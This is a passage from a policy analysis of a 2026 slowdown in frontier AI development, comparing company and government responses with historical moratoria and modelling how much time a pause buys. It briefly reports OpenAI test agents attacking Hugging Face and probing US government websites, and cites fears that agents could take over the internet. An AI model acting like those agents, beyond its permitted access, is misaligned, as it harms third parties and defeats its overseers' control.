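This reasoning is strongest if an AI pause is a pure weakest-link good. If its benefit is closer to the sum of each company's restraint, a company that slows down alone still takes some pressure off the rest. Mowshowitz (2026) made a similar objection to Anthropic's wider strategy in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Anthropic hopes to lead the field and set an example on safety, but in Mowshowitz's view this also encourages other companies to race towards superintelligence (AI far more capable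 than people). The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, cited the February decision when it organised a November statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company".

### The September endorsements

By the summer of 2026, many people inside the companies wanted a way to slow down. In a July statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for slowing down. A later copy lists 1,386 names. The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, but none of them promised to slow down. They wrote that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down on its own.

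That month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI paused development of its models. Amodei gave this attack as one of two reasons for the essay he published on 12 September. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet. His other reason was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. According to a Fudan University summary of Anthropic's figures, by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its own software, up from less than 10% before early 2025.

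Amodei called for "pacing", by which he meant giving companies enough time to make their models safe. He said this did not mean halting training. He proposed three steps.

| Step | Who would act | Who had committed to it by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators: outside experts with employee-like access check a company's safety work | Each frontier company | Anthropic; OpenAI said it would do the same |
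| Democratic coordination: common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress | Companies in democracies, with government support | Nobody |
| Global coordination: agreements with authoritarian governments, with checks on compliance | The United States, other democracies and China | Nobody, though the United States and China had agreed to share information |

Only the first step bound anyone, and Anthropic was held to it only by its own promise. The evaluators get desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they find (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). They don't slow anything down themselves, but a company's rivals can't trust its promise to slow down until someone can see inside the company, which can't be done with satellites or air samplers.

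The second step raises a legal problem because competitors who agree to limit what they produce may be breaking antitrust law. Governments did not face this problem when they negotiated over battleships or whales. Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Constantin noted that the European Union could not grant one, because it abolished such individual exemptions in 2004.

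Rival companies endorsed the essay within hours. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), Musk wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared, Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12:30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct that evening. Satya Nadella of Microsoft also agreed, according to *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026). Jensen Huang had dissented two days earlier. His company, Nvidia, sells the chips the others use, so it had the most obvious commercial reason to object.

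Altman was the only rival to add a specific commitment, which was to embedded evaluators. Three days later he said that OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress, but that pacing did not mean stopping (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman*). None of the companies said how much it would slow down.

OpenAI did pause training of its latest models soon afterwards, on 25 September, but for a different reason. Hours earlier, it had disclosed that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on US government websites. This was its second halt in three months (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". It was the most complete halt of the year by a leading company, but it was an emergency stop by one developer, and its rivals apparently carried on.

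### How Washington and Beijing responded

President Donald Trump rejected the idea. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". After meeting the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, later that month, he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was leading China by a lot and meant to keep its lead. Amodei had argued for using that lead to make AI safer. He wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as they were ahead, since projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would otherwise overtake them.

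Members of the House of Representatives were "begging" Speaker Mike Johnson to keep the chamber in session and act on AI, according to Berkowitz. This is evidence of pressure on House leaders, but not of what they thought about a slowdown. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go much further and force a pause by law, but Congress had passed no such law by early December.

Trump and Xi agreed to share information on AI dangers and to coordinate on safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei welcomed the White House's steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. A hotline could help each government learn about an accident before it spreads and would give officials on both sides a reason to talk regularly, but it would not limit what either country may train.

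On 29 September Trump and the companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Amodei wrote that it advocated industry-wide steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Reuters reported that the White House announced deadlines on 3 December, with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, agreeing to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The administration had therefore rejected slower progress but accepted more oversight. If the auditors get enough access, the accord could extend Amodei's first step to companies that had not promised it. But the measures announced on 3 December don't restrict the speed of development.

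People outside government were more suspicious of the companies' motives. In September, David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their call was "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to shape the rules against smaller rivals. In November he attacked Anthropic's model legislation in a post that the Chinese technology outlet InfoQ (2026) translated. Amodei had said that the rules would apply entirely or mainly to frontier companies. According to Sacks, the draft covered any model trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, about 1% of what the largest models now use, and counted later fine-tuning towards the total. State laws in California and New York set the threshold ten times higher. If Sacks described the draft correctly, his objection to the threshold is reasonable, but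 it doesn't show that slowing the largest developers would be a mistake.

In September, Berkowitz saw no similar mood in China. Chinese commentators also noticed a tension in Amodei's plan. InfoQ pointed out in a section heading that he was seeking safety cooperation with China while tightening controls on chip exports. He also wanted to limit Chinese access to foreign data centres and stop Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones.

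To Beijing, this can easily look like containment, with a rival asking China to slow down while also trying to keep it behind. Amodei would presumably reply that a slowdown is only safe if China can't catch up during it. Both views have some merit. Export controls make it safer for American companies to slow down alone, but they probably also make it harder to reach an agreement with China.

### What Anthropic did in November

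On 30 November Amodei announced several measures that Anthropic had adopted without waiting for a law:

- It delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, and smaller-scale research continues in the meantime.
- As a trial, it will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety and security work can use the new model immediately.
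- It paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.
- It had already moved dozens of technical staff from its main capability teams to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others.

The delay is meant to make the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up) harder to steal and to improve its alignment (how well it behaves as its developers intend). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that no safety incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) reports that he may extend the delay in January if progress is too slow.

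Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that the waiting period is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require, and that he described the voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. The waiting period addresses recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better models with less and less human involvement. Any wait stops a new model from starting work on its successor as soon as its own training ends.

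Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company three months ahead would lose nearly half its lead if all its other work stopped too. But research continues, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Investors do not seem to have expected much harm, since Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, less than two weeks after they began trading. But one day's price is weak evidence, because investors may have been responding to other news.

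The announcement is also hard to check from outside. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that moving so many researchers was a real sacrifice. The embedded evaluators could settle the question if they have access to the company's earlier training schedule and publish what they find.

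No rival appears to have matched the delay or the waiting period by early December. Hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed a limit on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, which developers could raise as safety methods improve. They also wanted companies to show they had adequate safeguards before their models crossed certain capability levels. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, in *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展"踩刹车"* (2026), described the plan as less specific than Anthropic's, with no role for government and no means of enforcement. OpenAI pointed to its September halt as proof that it too had accepted a competitive disadvantage. That is fair, but the halt followed a series of incidents, and OpenAI did not promise another halt of any fixed length.

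Companies would also need a common unit for any shared limit. The naval powers could measure ships' tonnage and the size of their guns. OpenAI suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses some of the improvement from letting models reason step by step. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted that OpenAI would soon find out how hard it is to get every frontier developer to agree on a method.

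### Pacing, or pausing first

Amodei still opposes a full pause. He called stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build AI safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

The AI Futures Project wants to reverse the order and pause first. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argued for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to buy time and partly to show China that the United States is serious. American negotiators would then try very hard to agree on an international slowdown. Development would resume only if that failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, and it would then proceed as slowly as possible without losing to China.

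Much of the disagreement is about how long it will take to make advanced AI safe. Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland expects the work to take many years, far longer than the American lead, and concludes that an agreement with China is probably necessary. Amodei himself puts the lead over Chinese models at rarely more than six to twelve months. If democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, they cannot get the year or two he wants without holding China back or reaching an agreement with it, and he proposes to try both.

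The two sides also disagree about what a pause would achieve in Beijing. Lifland thinks it would make American proposals more credible, but this is untested because the United States has never paused. Xi agreed to share safety information without an American pause, which suggests that some cooperation is possible without one, but sharing information requires China to give up much less than slowing down would.

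Another option would need no government involvement. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposed that a single company stop training frontier models, move its staff to alignment and product work, and resume training if nobody follows. Being able to resume limits how far the company falls behind, which addresses much of Anthropic's case for dropping its pause commitment in February. Irving also pointed out that one company can define a pause to suit its own teams and projects, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with competitors.

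Anthropic's November delay resembles this proposal but leaves out the provision about other companies. Amodei tied the end of the delay to Anthropic's own progress on safety, so the delay won't get longer or shorter if a rival ignores it. It sets an example for competitors, but doesn't give them any additional reason to follow it.

### Whether the slowdown is holding

There is little compliance to judge so far. Most of the companies that endorsed pacing in September made no promises that an outsider could catch them breaking. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, as it said it would, and its training delay can't be complete before January. The 14-day rule won't be tested until Anthropic finishes a new frontier model and has to leave the model out of capabilities research for two weeks.

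The activity test shows no sign so far that AI development has slowed. In November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The estimate is for October, so it can't show the effect of the November measures, but it suggests that the September endorsements had not yet had a large effect at the company that started them. Leakage is possible even inside Anthropic, because the processors that would have pretrained the next model can run other experiments. Navies similarly built cruisers instead of battleships in the 1920s.

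Whether the slowdown serves its purpose depends on what the companies do with the time. If Anthropic comes out of the six weeks with weights that are much harder to steal and better methods for training its next model, the delay would be worthwhile even if it barely changed the pace of the field. Outsiders can't yet tell whether this is happening, or how much ground Chinese developers or American rivals will gain in the meantime.

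In January Anthropic will have to decide whether its safety work is good enough to start pretraining. If a competitor has pulled ahead by then, the reasoning that led Anthropic to drop its pause commitment in February 2026 will be an argument for starting anyway.

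## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The seven cases include nine separate halts, because the nuclear powers stopped testing twice and the case on driftnets and CFCs covers two campaigns that had little in common apart from trade pressure.

| Halt | Who stayed out, left or cheated | Route | How others could tell | What outsiders lost or risked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships, 1922–1936 | Japan | Withdrew with two years' notice | Naval attachés, press reports, guesswork | Limits on rival fleets |
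| Nuclear tests, 1958–1961 | France, then the Soviet Union | Never joined; openly resumed | Air samples and seismometers | Little except goodwill |
| Nuclear tests, since the 1990s | India, Pakistan, North Korea | Never signed | Worldwide monitoring network | Trade and aid, through sanctions |
| Whaling, since 1986 | Norway, Japan, Soviet Union, Iceland | Objection, research permits, reservation, withdrawal | Mostly the whalers' own reports | Fishing rights and fish exports |
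| Driftnets, since 1992 | Some Italian boats | Kept fishing | Patrols and port records | Fish exports |
| CFCs, since 1989 | Developing countries at first; later, Chinese foam makers | Joined late; secret production | Air samples taken abroad | Trade with members; grants |
| Deep-sea mining | United States | Never ratified | Public licence applications | Secure title to the minerals (untested) |
| Biology research | Soviet weapons laboratories, He Jiankui, some privately funded work | Secrecy; gaps in funding rules | Rarely, before publication | Grants and reputation |
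| Frontier AI, 2026 | Almost every developer | Promised nothing specific | Only from inside the company | Nothing |

The results on the three tests are partly matters of judgement, above all in the last column.

| Halt | Compliance | Activity | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships | Yes, until it expired | Yes, though navies built more cruisers | Partly |
| Nuclear tests, 1958–1961 | Yes, for under three years | Barely; most tests moved to other years | No |
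| Nuclear tests, since the 1990s | Yes for large tests, disputed for tiny ones | Yes | Partly |
| Whaling | Yes, with legal exemptions | Yes | Probably |
| Driftnets | Mostly | Yes in the North Pacific | Probably |
| CFCs | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| Deep-sea mining | Yes so far | Unclear, since mining may not pay | So far |
| Biology research | Yes in visible laboratories | Slightly | Unclear |
| Frontier AI | Too early | No sign of it | Too early |

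Members mostly complied, so compliance can't explain why some halts achieved much more than others.

### The outsiders' share, and the threat they pose

A halt that covers nearly everyone involved should work better than one that covers half of them, and several cases fit this pattern. The five naval powers of 1922 were almost the only countries able to compete in building battleships. Three fleets dominated driftnet fishing in the North Pacific, and all three stopped. France and China did not join the 1963 test ban, but they accounted for only a small share of atmospheric testing. In AI, almost nobody has promised a specific slowdown, and development has not visibly slowed.

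Whaling fits this explanation poorly. Objectors killed 97% of the whales taken in 1986, so the moratorium should have achieved almost nothing, yet the catch fell by 95% in two years. The first nuclear testing halt, by contrast, collapsed even though its only outsider carried out just four tests. The pause on deep-sea mining is under strain from a country whose companies have not yet mined anything commercially. An outsider's share of the activity is a good measure of the damage when harm adds up across countries, as it does with fallout, but a poor guide to how members will react.

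Countries' reactions to an outsider seem to depend more on whether the outsider's gain makes them less safe. Britain, France and the United States raised their battleship limits because of what Japan might be building. Soviet commanders wanted new weapons in 1961, and President Trump refused to slow AI to keep the American lead over China. Norwegian whaling endangers no other country, and none appears to have resumed whaling in response.

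An outside threat seems to break a halt only when copying the outsider would help. North Korea's six nuclear tests alarmed several governments, but none of the five older nuclear powers tested in reply. The United States had already tested so often that it had little to learn from another test. Pakistan, which had never tested, answered India's tests with its own within three weeks. Members that are well ahead may also wait. Britain and the United States kept to the battleship halt for two years after Japan gave notice that it would leave, largely because they expected to win any race that followed. Some countries leave for reasons unrelated to security, as Japan and Iceland did when they left the whaling commission.

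### Something the outsiders need

Members brought outsiders in most effectively when they controlled a market or a source of money. Taiwan gave up driftnets under American pressure, South Korea joined the Montreal Protocol partly to protect its exports, and Japan dropped its whaling objection to keep its fishing rights in American waters. Research grants work similarly, which is why American rules mattered to a virus laboratory in Rotterdam.

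The same cases also show that governments can easily leave this power unused. Norway stopped commercial whaling under threat of American sanctions, then resumed in 1993 even though the same sanctions laws were still in force. American courts found that Italy was breaking the driftnet rules, but could not make the president punish an ally. Members of the seabed authority could close their ports and processing plants to an American mining venture, but none appears to have done so.

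North Korea is a different kind of counterexample. It carried out five of its six nuclear tests while already under United Nations sanctions, presumably because it valued the weapon more than the trade. In the successful cases, the outsiders had a commercial interest that was worth less to them than the market they stood to lose. The threat of losing a market is not always necessary, though, since the five older nuclear powers have gone without large tests for thirty years for other reasons.

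### Visible violations and proportionate responses

Governments limited the 1963 test ban to tests they could detect from abroad, and it worked within those limits. Air samples from South Korea and Japan exposed the illegal CFC-11 emissions in eastern China. Cheating went on for decades where outsiders could not observe it, as with Soviet whaling and the Soviet germ weapons programme.

But most of the serious challenges were open. Japan gave formal notice of withdrawal in 1934, the Soviet Union announced its tests in 1961, Norway declared its whale quotas, and Trump signed a public order on seabed mining. Better monitoring would not have helped in any of these cases. Monitoring can even hasten a treaty's end if the only available response to cheating is to leave, as the United States left its missile treaty with Russia in 2019.

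These cases offer an argument for giving members an option between full compliance and exit. Britain used the naval treaty's matching clause in 1936, and the treaty still ran to its agreed end. Norway's objection to the whaling moratorium let it hunt whales without leaving the commission. The 1958 pledges to suspend nuclear testing offered no such option, and the heaviest testing in history followed their collapse.

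This explanation has the weakest support of the five, and the evidence against it is at least as good as the evidence for it. The second nuclear halt has no matching clause and has already lasted more than ten times as long as the first. The Montreal Protocol does not let members make more CFCs when an outsider does, and every country joined. Support for matching clauses comes almost entirely from one family of naval treaties, whose members used them only when the limits were about to expire or no longer covered the main holdout.

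The cases share a fairly narrow pattern. Members loosen or leave a halt when an outsider's activity endangers them and doing the same would help. Outsiders with a commercial interest in the activity comply when members control a market that those outsiders value more than the activity, and are willing to close it. Visibility and proportionate responses seem to affect how a halt fails more than whether it fails.

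### Landmines: a treaty outside the seven cases

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty is a useful check on this pattern. It permanently bans antipersonnel mines, but members can withdraw, so like a moratorium, it can lose members. The United States, Russia and China never joined. Negotiators had bypassed the UN's usual arms talks, where every state had to agree, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Members must destroy their stocks within four years and clear their mined land within ten, and they cannot opt out of individual provisions.

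The pattern implies that the big outsiders would stay out, since members controlled nothing the outsiders needed. It also implies that members next to a hostile outsider would be the first to leave, once they thought mines would help them.

In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty, citing the military threat from Russia and Belarus. Finland followed in April. A member can withdraw with six months' notice, but not while it is engaged in an armed conflict. According to ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025*, the yearly report of a coalition of campaign groups, the three Baltic states gave notice together in late June 2025, Finland in July and Poland in August. The Baltic withdrawals took effect on 27 December, Finland's on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February.

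*Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) describes the withdrawals from the treaty as the largest number from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. At their December 2025 meeting, the remaining members expressed "regret" but attached no penalty to leaving. Five of them, led by New Zealand, thought the wording too weak. As with Italy's driftnets, the countries that left were allies of many of the countries that might have objected.

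The pattern fits the withdrawals well. Eight of Russia's land neighbours belonged to the treaty at the start of 2025. Five have since withdrawn, and a sixth, Ukraine, says it has suspended the treaty. Only Norway and Belarus, a Russian ally, have done neither. No member elsewhere has left. Norway fits the pattern poorly, since it borders Russia and belongs to NATO.

The pattern fits the timing less well. Russia was already outside the treaty when these countries joined. Lithuania ratified in 2003, Estonia and Latvia joined in the next two years, and Finland ratified in 2012, followed by Poland (Delval and Rogers, 2025, *Legality and Reality*). They began to reconsider only after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

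Even then their armed forces were slow to ask for mines. In 2022 Finland's defence forces said antipersonnel mines were not a critical capability. Latvia's armed forces advised against withdrawal in January 2024, and their commander said far more efficient weapons could do the same job. Estonia's commander told a parliamentary committee in December 2024 that there was currently no need to leave, but three months later the ministers recommended leaving.

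This could mean that politicians overruled the soldiers, or that the soldiers changed their view as they learned more from the war. *Från umbärlig till nödvändig* ("From dispensable to necessary"), a study of the Finnish decision by the Swedish defence agency FOI, gives most weight to changed assessments of Russian strategy and tactics, but also lists political shifts in Finland and the United States. If FOI is right, the perceived usefulness of mines changed, and that is the part of the pattern that is hardest to observe in advance.

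Ukraine's case bears on the fifth explanation. Ukraine could not lawfully withdraw from the treaty while at war, so in July 2025 it told the United Nations that it would "suspend the operation" of the treaty until the war ended. The other members replied that the treaty does not allow this. They were almost certainly right about the law, but it makes the treaty least flexible when a country is under attack, which is also when the country is most tempted to break it.

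A matching clause would have given Ukraine and its neighbours a legal alternative, but it would hardly have limited them, because Russia has an estimated 26.5 million antipersonnel mines to match. *Finland's Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push* (Zaghloul, 2026) reported that Finland plans to buy one million mines for €100 million, with contracts due by late 2027 and production from 2028. With a matching clause, Finland could have bought all of them and stayed in the treaty. It would still have had to report its stocks and clear any land it mined, but the treaty would have permitted the weapon it was meant to stigmatise.

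### What the mine ban achieved without the great powers

Before some members withdrew, the Mine Ban Treaty had done better than the pattern in these cases would suggest. Ninety-four members finished destroying their stockpiles, which totaled more than 55 million mines. But Greece and Ukraine missed their deadlines of 2008 and 2010 and still hold 3.6 million mines between them.

The estimate of stocks held outside the treaty fell even further, from 160 million mines in 1999 to under 50 million, but probably almost all of that drop corrects an error in the first figure. The campaigners had estimated China's stock at 110 million, and in 2014 China told them it had fewer than five million. Russia, Pakistan, India, China and the United States now hold about 45 million between them. The treaty therefore removed a large share of the world's mines but may have had little effect on the biggest stockpiles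 outside it.

Countries outside the landmine treaty changed most in their trade in mines. ICBL-CMC began reporting in 1999 and did not conclusively document a single transfer between states until November 2024, when the United States announced that it would send mines to Ukraine. At least nine non-members, including Russia and China, had formally halted exports. Some trade seems to have continued, since mine clearers in Afghanistan found Iranian mines stamped 1999 and 2000. The treaty also doesn't account for all of the change, because the American export moratorium dates from 1992. But nobody threatened these exporters with sanctions, and the pattern drawn from the seven cases doesn't explain why they stopped. ICBL-CMC attributes the change to the campaign against mines and the stigma that the treaty created.

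The effect on casualties is less clear. ICBL-CMC's records begin in 1999, the year the treaty took effect, so they provide no earlier baseline. Through 2024, they show 165,724 people killed or injured by mines and other leftover explosives, about 6,400 a year. The annual total fell from 7,093 in 2020 to 4,709 in 2022, then rose to 6,279 in 2024. The International Committee of the Red Cross credits the treaty with reducing civilian casualties, and that may well be true in countries that cleared their land. But more than half of the 2024 casualties occurred in countries outside the treaty, and a third of all casualties came from improvised mines, many of them laid by armed groups that cannot join a treaty between states.

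Casualties rose again in 2025, to 6,929, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). The withdrawals cannot have caused this, because the first took effect four days before the year ended. Myanmar and Syria, neither of which is a member, accounted for half of the total. These counts are also uncertain. Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Preliminary Casualty Data* (2026) listed 745 casualties for Myanmar, but the final figure was 1,891.

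It is too early to measure the effects of the exits. The treaty has 162 members, including Lebanon, which joined in 2026. Finland, Lithuania and Poland have said that they will produce mines, and *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms* (Newdick, 2026) reported in October that Finland was moving to restart domestic production. The United States had used antipersonnel mines only once since the treaty took effect, in Afghanistan in 2002. In December 2025 its defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, removed the geographic limits on their use by American forces. He did so after the five countries had announced their exits, but there is no evidence that the exits caused his decision.

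The pattern therefore identified most of the countries that left, but it did not predict when they would leave or that the exporters would show restraint. Explaining past exits is also much easier than forecasting new ones.

### Why nine halts can't settle the question

Nine halts are too few to cover the 32 possible combinations of five explanations that can each be true or false. Some of the explanations also occur together. In the whaling, driftnet and CFC cases, members had strong trade leverage and faced no military threat from the outsiders, so we can't tell from those cases which of the two mattered more. North Korea comes closest to combining a military threat with heavy economic pressure, and the pressure failed. Restrictions on AI chips would also combine the two.

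The cases are not independent of one another either, since American officials used the same law, the Pelly Amendment, against both whalers and driftnet fleets. Three of the nine halts are also still disputed.

Changing demand is a rival explanation that fits the record about as well as any of the five. By the 1990s the main nuclear powers had less need for tests, few people wanted whale meat, the driftnet fleets were ageing, CFCs had substitutes and nobody had shown that seabed mining was profitable. All of those halts held. Military demand was rising in 1936 and 1961, when other halts ended, as commercial demand for AI is now. The withdrawals from the mine ban also fit, since they came after the war in Ukraine had made mines look useful again.

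However, demand partly depended on the halts themselves. The prospect of regulation revived research on CFC substitutes, and trade bans closed most foreign markets for whale meat. The 1974 pause on recombinant DNA research also held even though scientists were eager to continue, but it was a short test of only seven months.

All nine halts are well known, and the tables omit proposed moratoria that nobody adopted, such as the AI pause of 2023. Including them would make moratoria look less successful.

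Leaving out technologies that countries quietly gave up has the opposite effect. Countries have started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Nuclear-powered aircraft were in serious development until cost and risk ended the work. The physicist Edward Teller's plan for a 10-gigaton bomb, 200 times as powerful as the largest ever tested, was never built. People probably underestimate how often restraint happens, because weapons that nobody built leave little trace and failures of arms control are easy to remember.

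The motives are often unclear as well. A government may drop a project because it is dangerous or expensive, or because two departments are fighting over it, and historians may later conclude that the technology was never practical. In the early nuclear age, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all considered "death dust", radioactive material to scatter over an enemy. All three gave up such weapons even though an attempt to ban them by treaty failed.

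## How much time an AI pause buys when outsiders continue

Suppose the leading AI developers stop and a rival carries on. How much later dangerous AI arrives depends on three quantities:

- *L* is the lead, the number of months by which the members are ahead of the outsider.
- *D* is the distance to danger, in months of progress at the members' speed before the pause.
- *r* is the catch-up rate, the outsider's speed as a fraction of that same speed.

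If the members stop entirely, the outsider draws level after *L*/*r* months and reaches the dangerous level after (*L* + *D*)/*r*. Without a pause, dangerous AI arrives after *D* months or (*L* + *D*)/*r* months, whichever is sooner. The time gained is the difference:

time gained = (*L* + *D*)/*r* − min(*D*, (*L* + *D*)/*r*)

The table uses a lead of nine months and a distance of 12 months. Its last column assumes the members restart at full speed once the outsider catches up.

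| Catch-up rate | Outsider draws level (months) | Outsider reaches danger (months) | Gained if members stay stopped (months) | Gained if members restart when level (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 15 | 35 | 23 | 15 |
| 1 | 9 | 21 | 9 | 9 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 14 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 10.5 | 0 | 0 |

Dario Amodei's rule that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead is the case where *r* is 1. If the outsider is slower, the members can stop for longer than their lead without falling behind.

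In this model, when the members stop doesn't affect when the outsider reaches the danger point, as long as they stop before that point. With a catch-up rate of 0.6, the outsider reaches it in month 35. A later pause does give safety researchers better models to study. This is the case for a "surgical" pause just before AI becomes dangerous, but nobody knows when that will be. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that a pause that starts and ends too early may add no time in the critical period, and recommends restrictions that governments can tighten or loosen as they learn more.

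### What sets the catch-up rate

Chips matter most to how much time a pause buys. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models AI progress as growth in the length of tasks an AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person. In that model, halving the growth of computing power also halves the growth in task length. Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, points out in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch AI doubts that better methods can make up for a tenfold gap.

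An outsider can also copy a stronger model through distillation, which means training on that model's outputs. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that this lets a developer reach similar abilities with several times less compute. US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, though analysts told Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, that this was not the only explanation for their progress. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that distillation gives a model's reasoning a useful start but argues that it is far from the main driver of Chinese progress.

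The dispute matters because a pause leaves outsiders with only existing work to copy. If the outsider depends on the members' models and published methods, its progress slows once the members stop, and slows again once it catches up and has nothing left to copy. If it doesn't, its progress continues at about the same rate. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) therefore divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. They want to know how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down, which today's gap does not show.

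Theft of model weights removes the lead all at once. In the example with a catch-up rate of 0.6, a theft on the first day of the pause would cut the time gained from 23 months to eight. With a rate of 1, the same theft would mean the pause gained no time.

Researchers who move can also take knowledge with them. At present, they are drawn mostly to the United States, where Epoch AI estimates that early-career pay at OpenAI and Anthropic is about twice DeepSeek's, even after adjusting for prices. A long pause could reverse that, because researchers who want to train frontier models would have to go where training continues.

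The model's least realistic assumption is that AI progress moves at a constant speed. AI already speeds up AI research, so progress that would take 12 months at today's pace might take six. Without a pause, members could therefore reach dangerous capabilities sooner than the model implies, and the outsider could get through the last part of its development faster too. A developer with more chips can also run more AI systems as researchers, so it would pull further ahead of developers with fewer chips if both kept going. Members that pause get no benefit from this advantage until they restart.

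### The American lead in 2026

Epoch AI has found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind. Then in July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the best American models in one test of web design. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported the result as overturning estimates of a six-to-12-month American lead.

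It probably didn't overturn them. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) estimates the gap in two ways. American models had reached Kimi K3's level on Epoch AI's index of general capability 4.4 to 5.3 months before Kimi K3 did. Chinese developers would need roughly 6.6 to 12.5 months to match Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model released in April, with central estimates just under nine. This second figure roughly corresponds to *L*/*r* in the model above. Dividing about five months by about nine gives a catch-up rate near 0.6, although the two gaps start from different dates.

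The lead also depends on the task. In a joint test by the British and American governments' AI institutes (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026), Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models averaged 28.5. On an index weighted towards everyday coding and office work, the backward-looking gap was less than two months. Chinese developers had been improving faster than American ones on that index since the autumn of 2025, so the catch-up rate on it is above 1.

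All these comparisons use released models, and American companies have stronger models that they haven't released. By late November the outlook for Chinese developers had worsened again. Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that these developers could fall as much as nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

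Estimates of compute favour the United States much more clearly. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the country has nine times as much compute as China, and that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Because extra chips bring diminishing returns, Parrack reckons that the American developer's research is only about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability, which implies a catch-up rate of about 0.53. China could raise that rate by pooling its chips in one project.

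AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts the US lead over China at four to eight months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped, because so much Chinese progress relies on American models and algorithms. Those estimates imply a catch-up rate between a third and two-thirds. If the distance to danger is 12 months, the members would gain 12 months if they restarted when China drew level, and 18 to 36 months if they never restarted.

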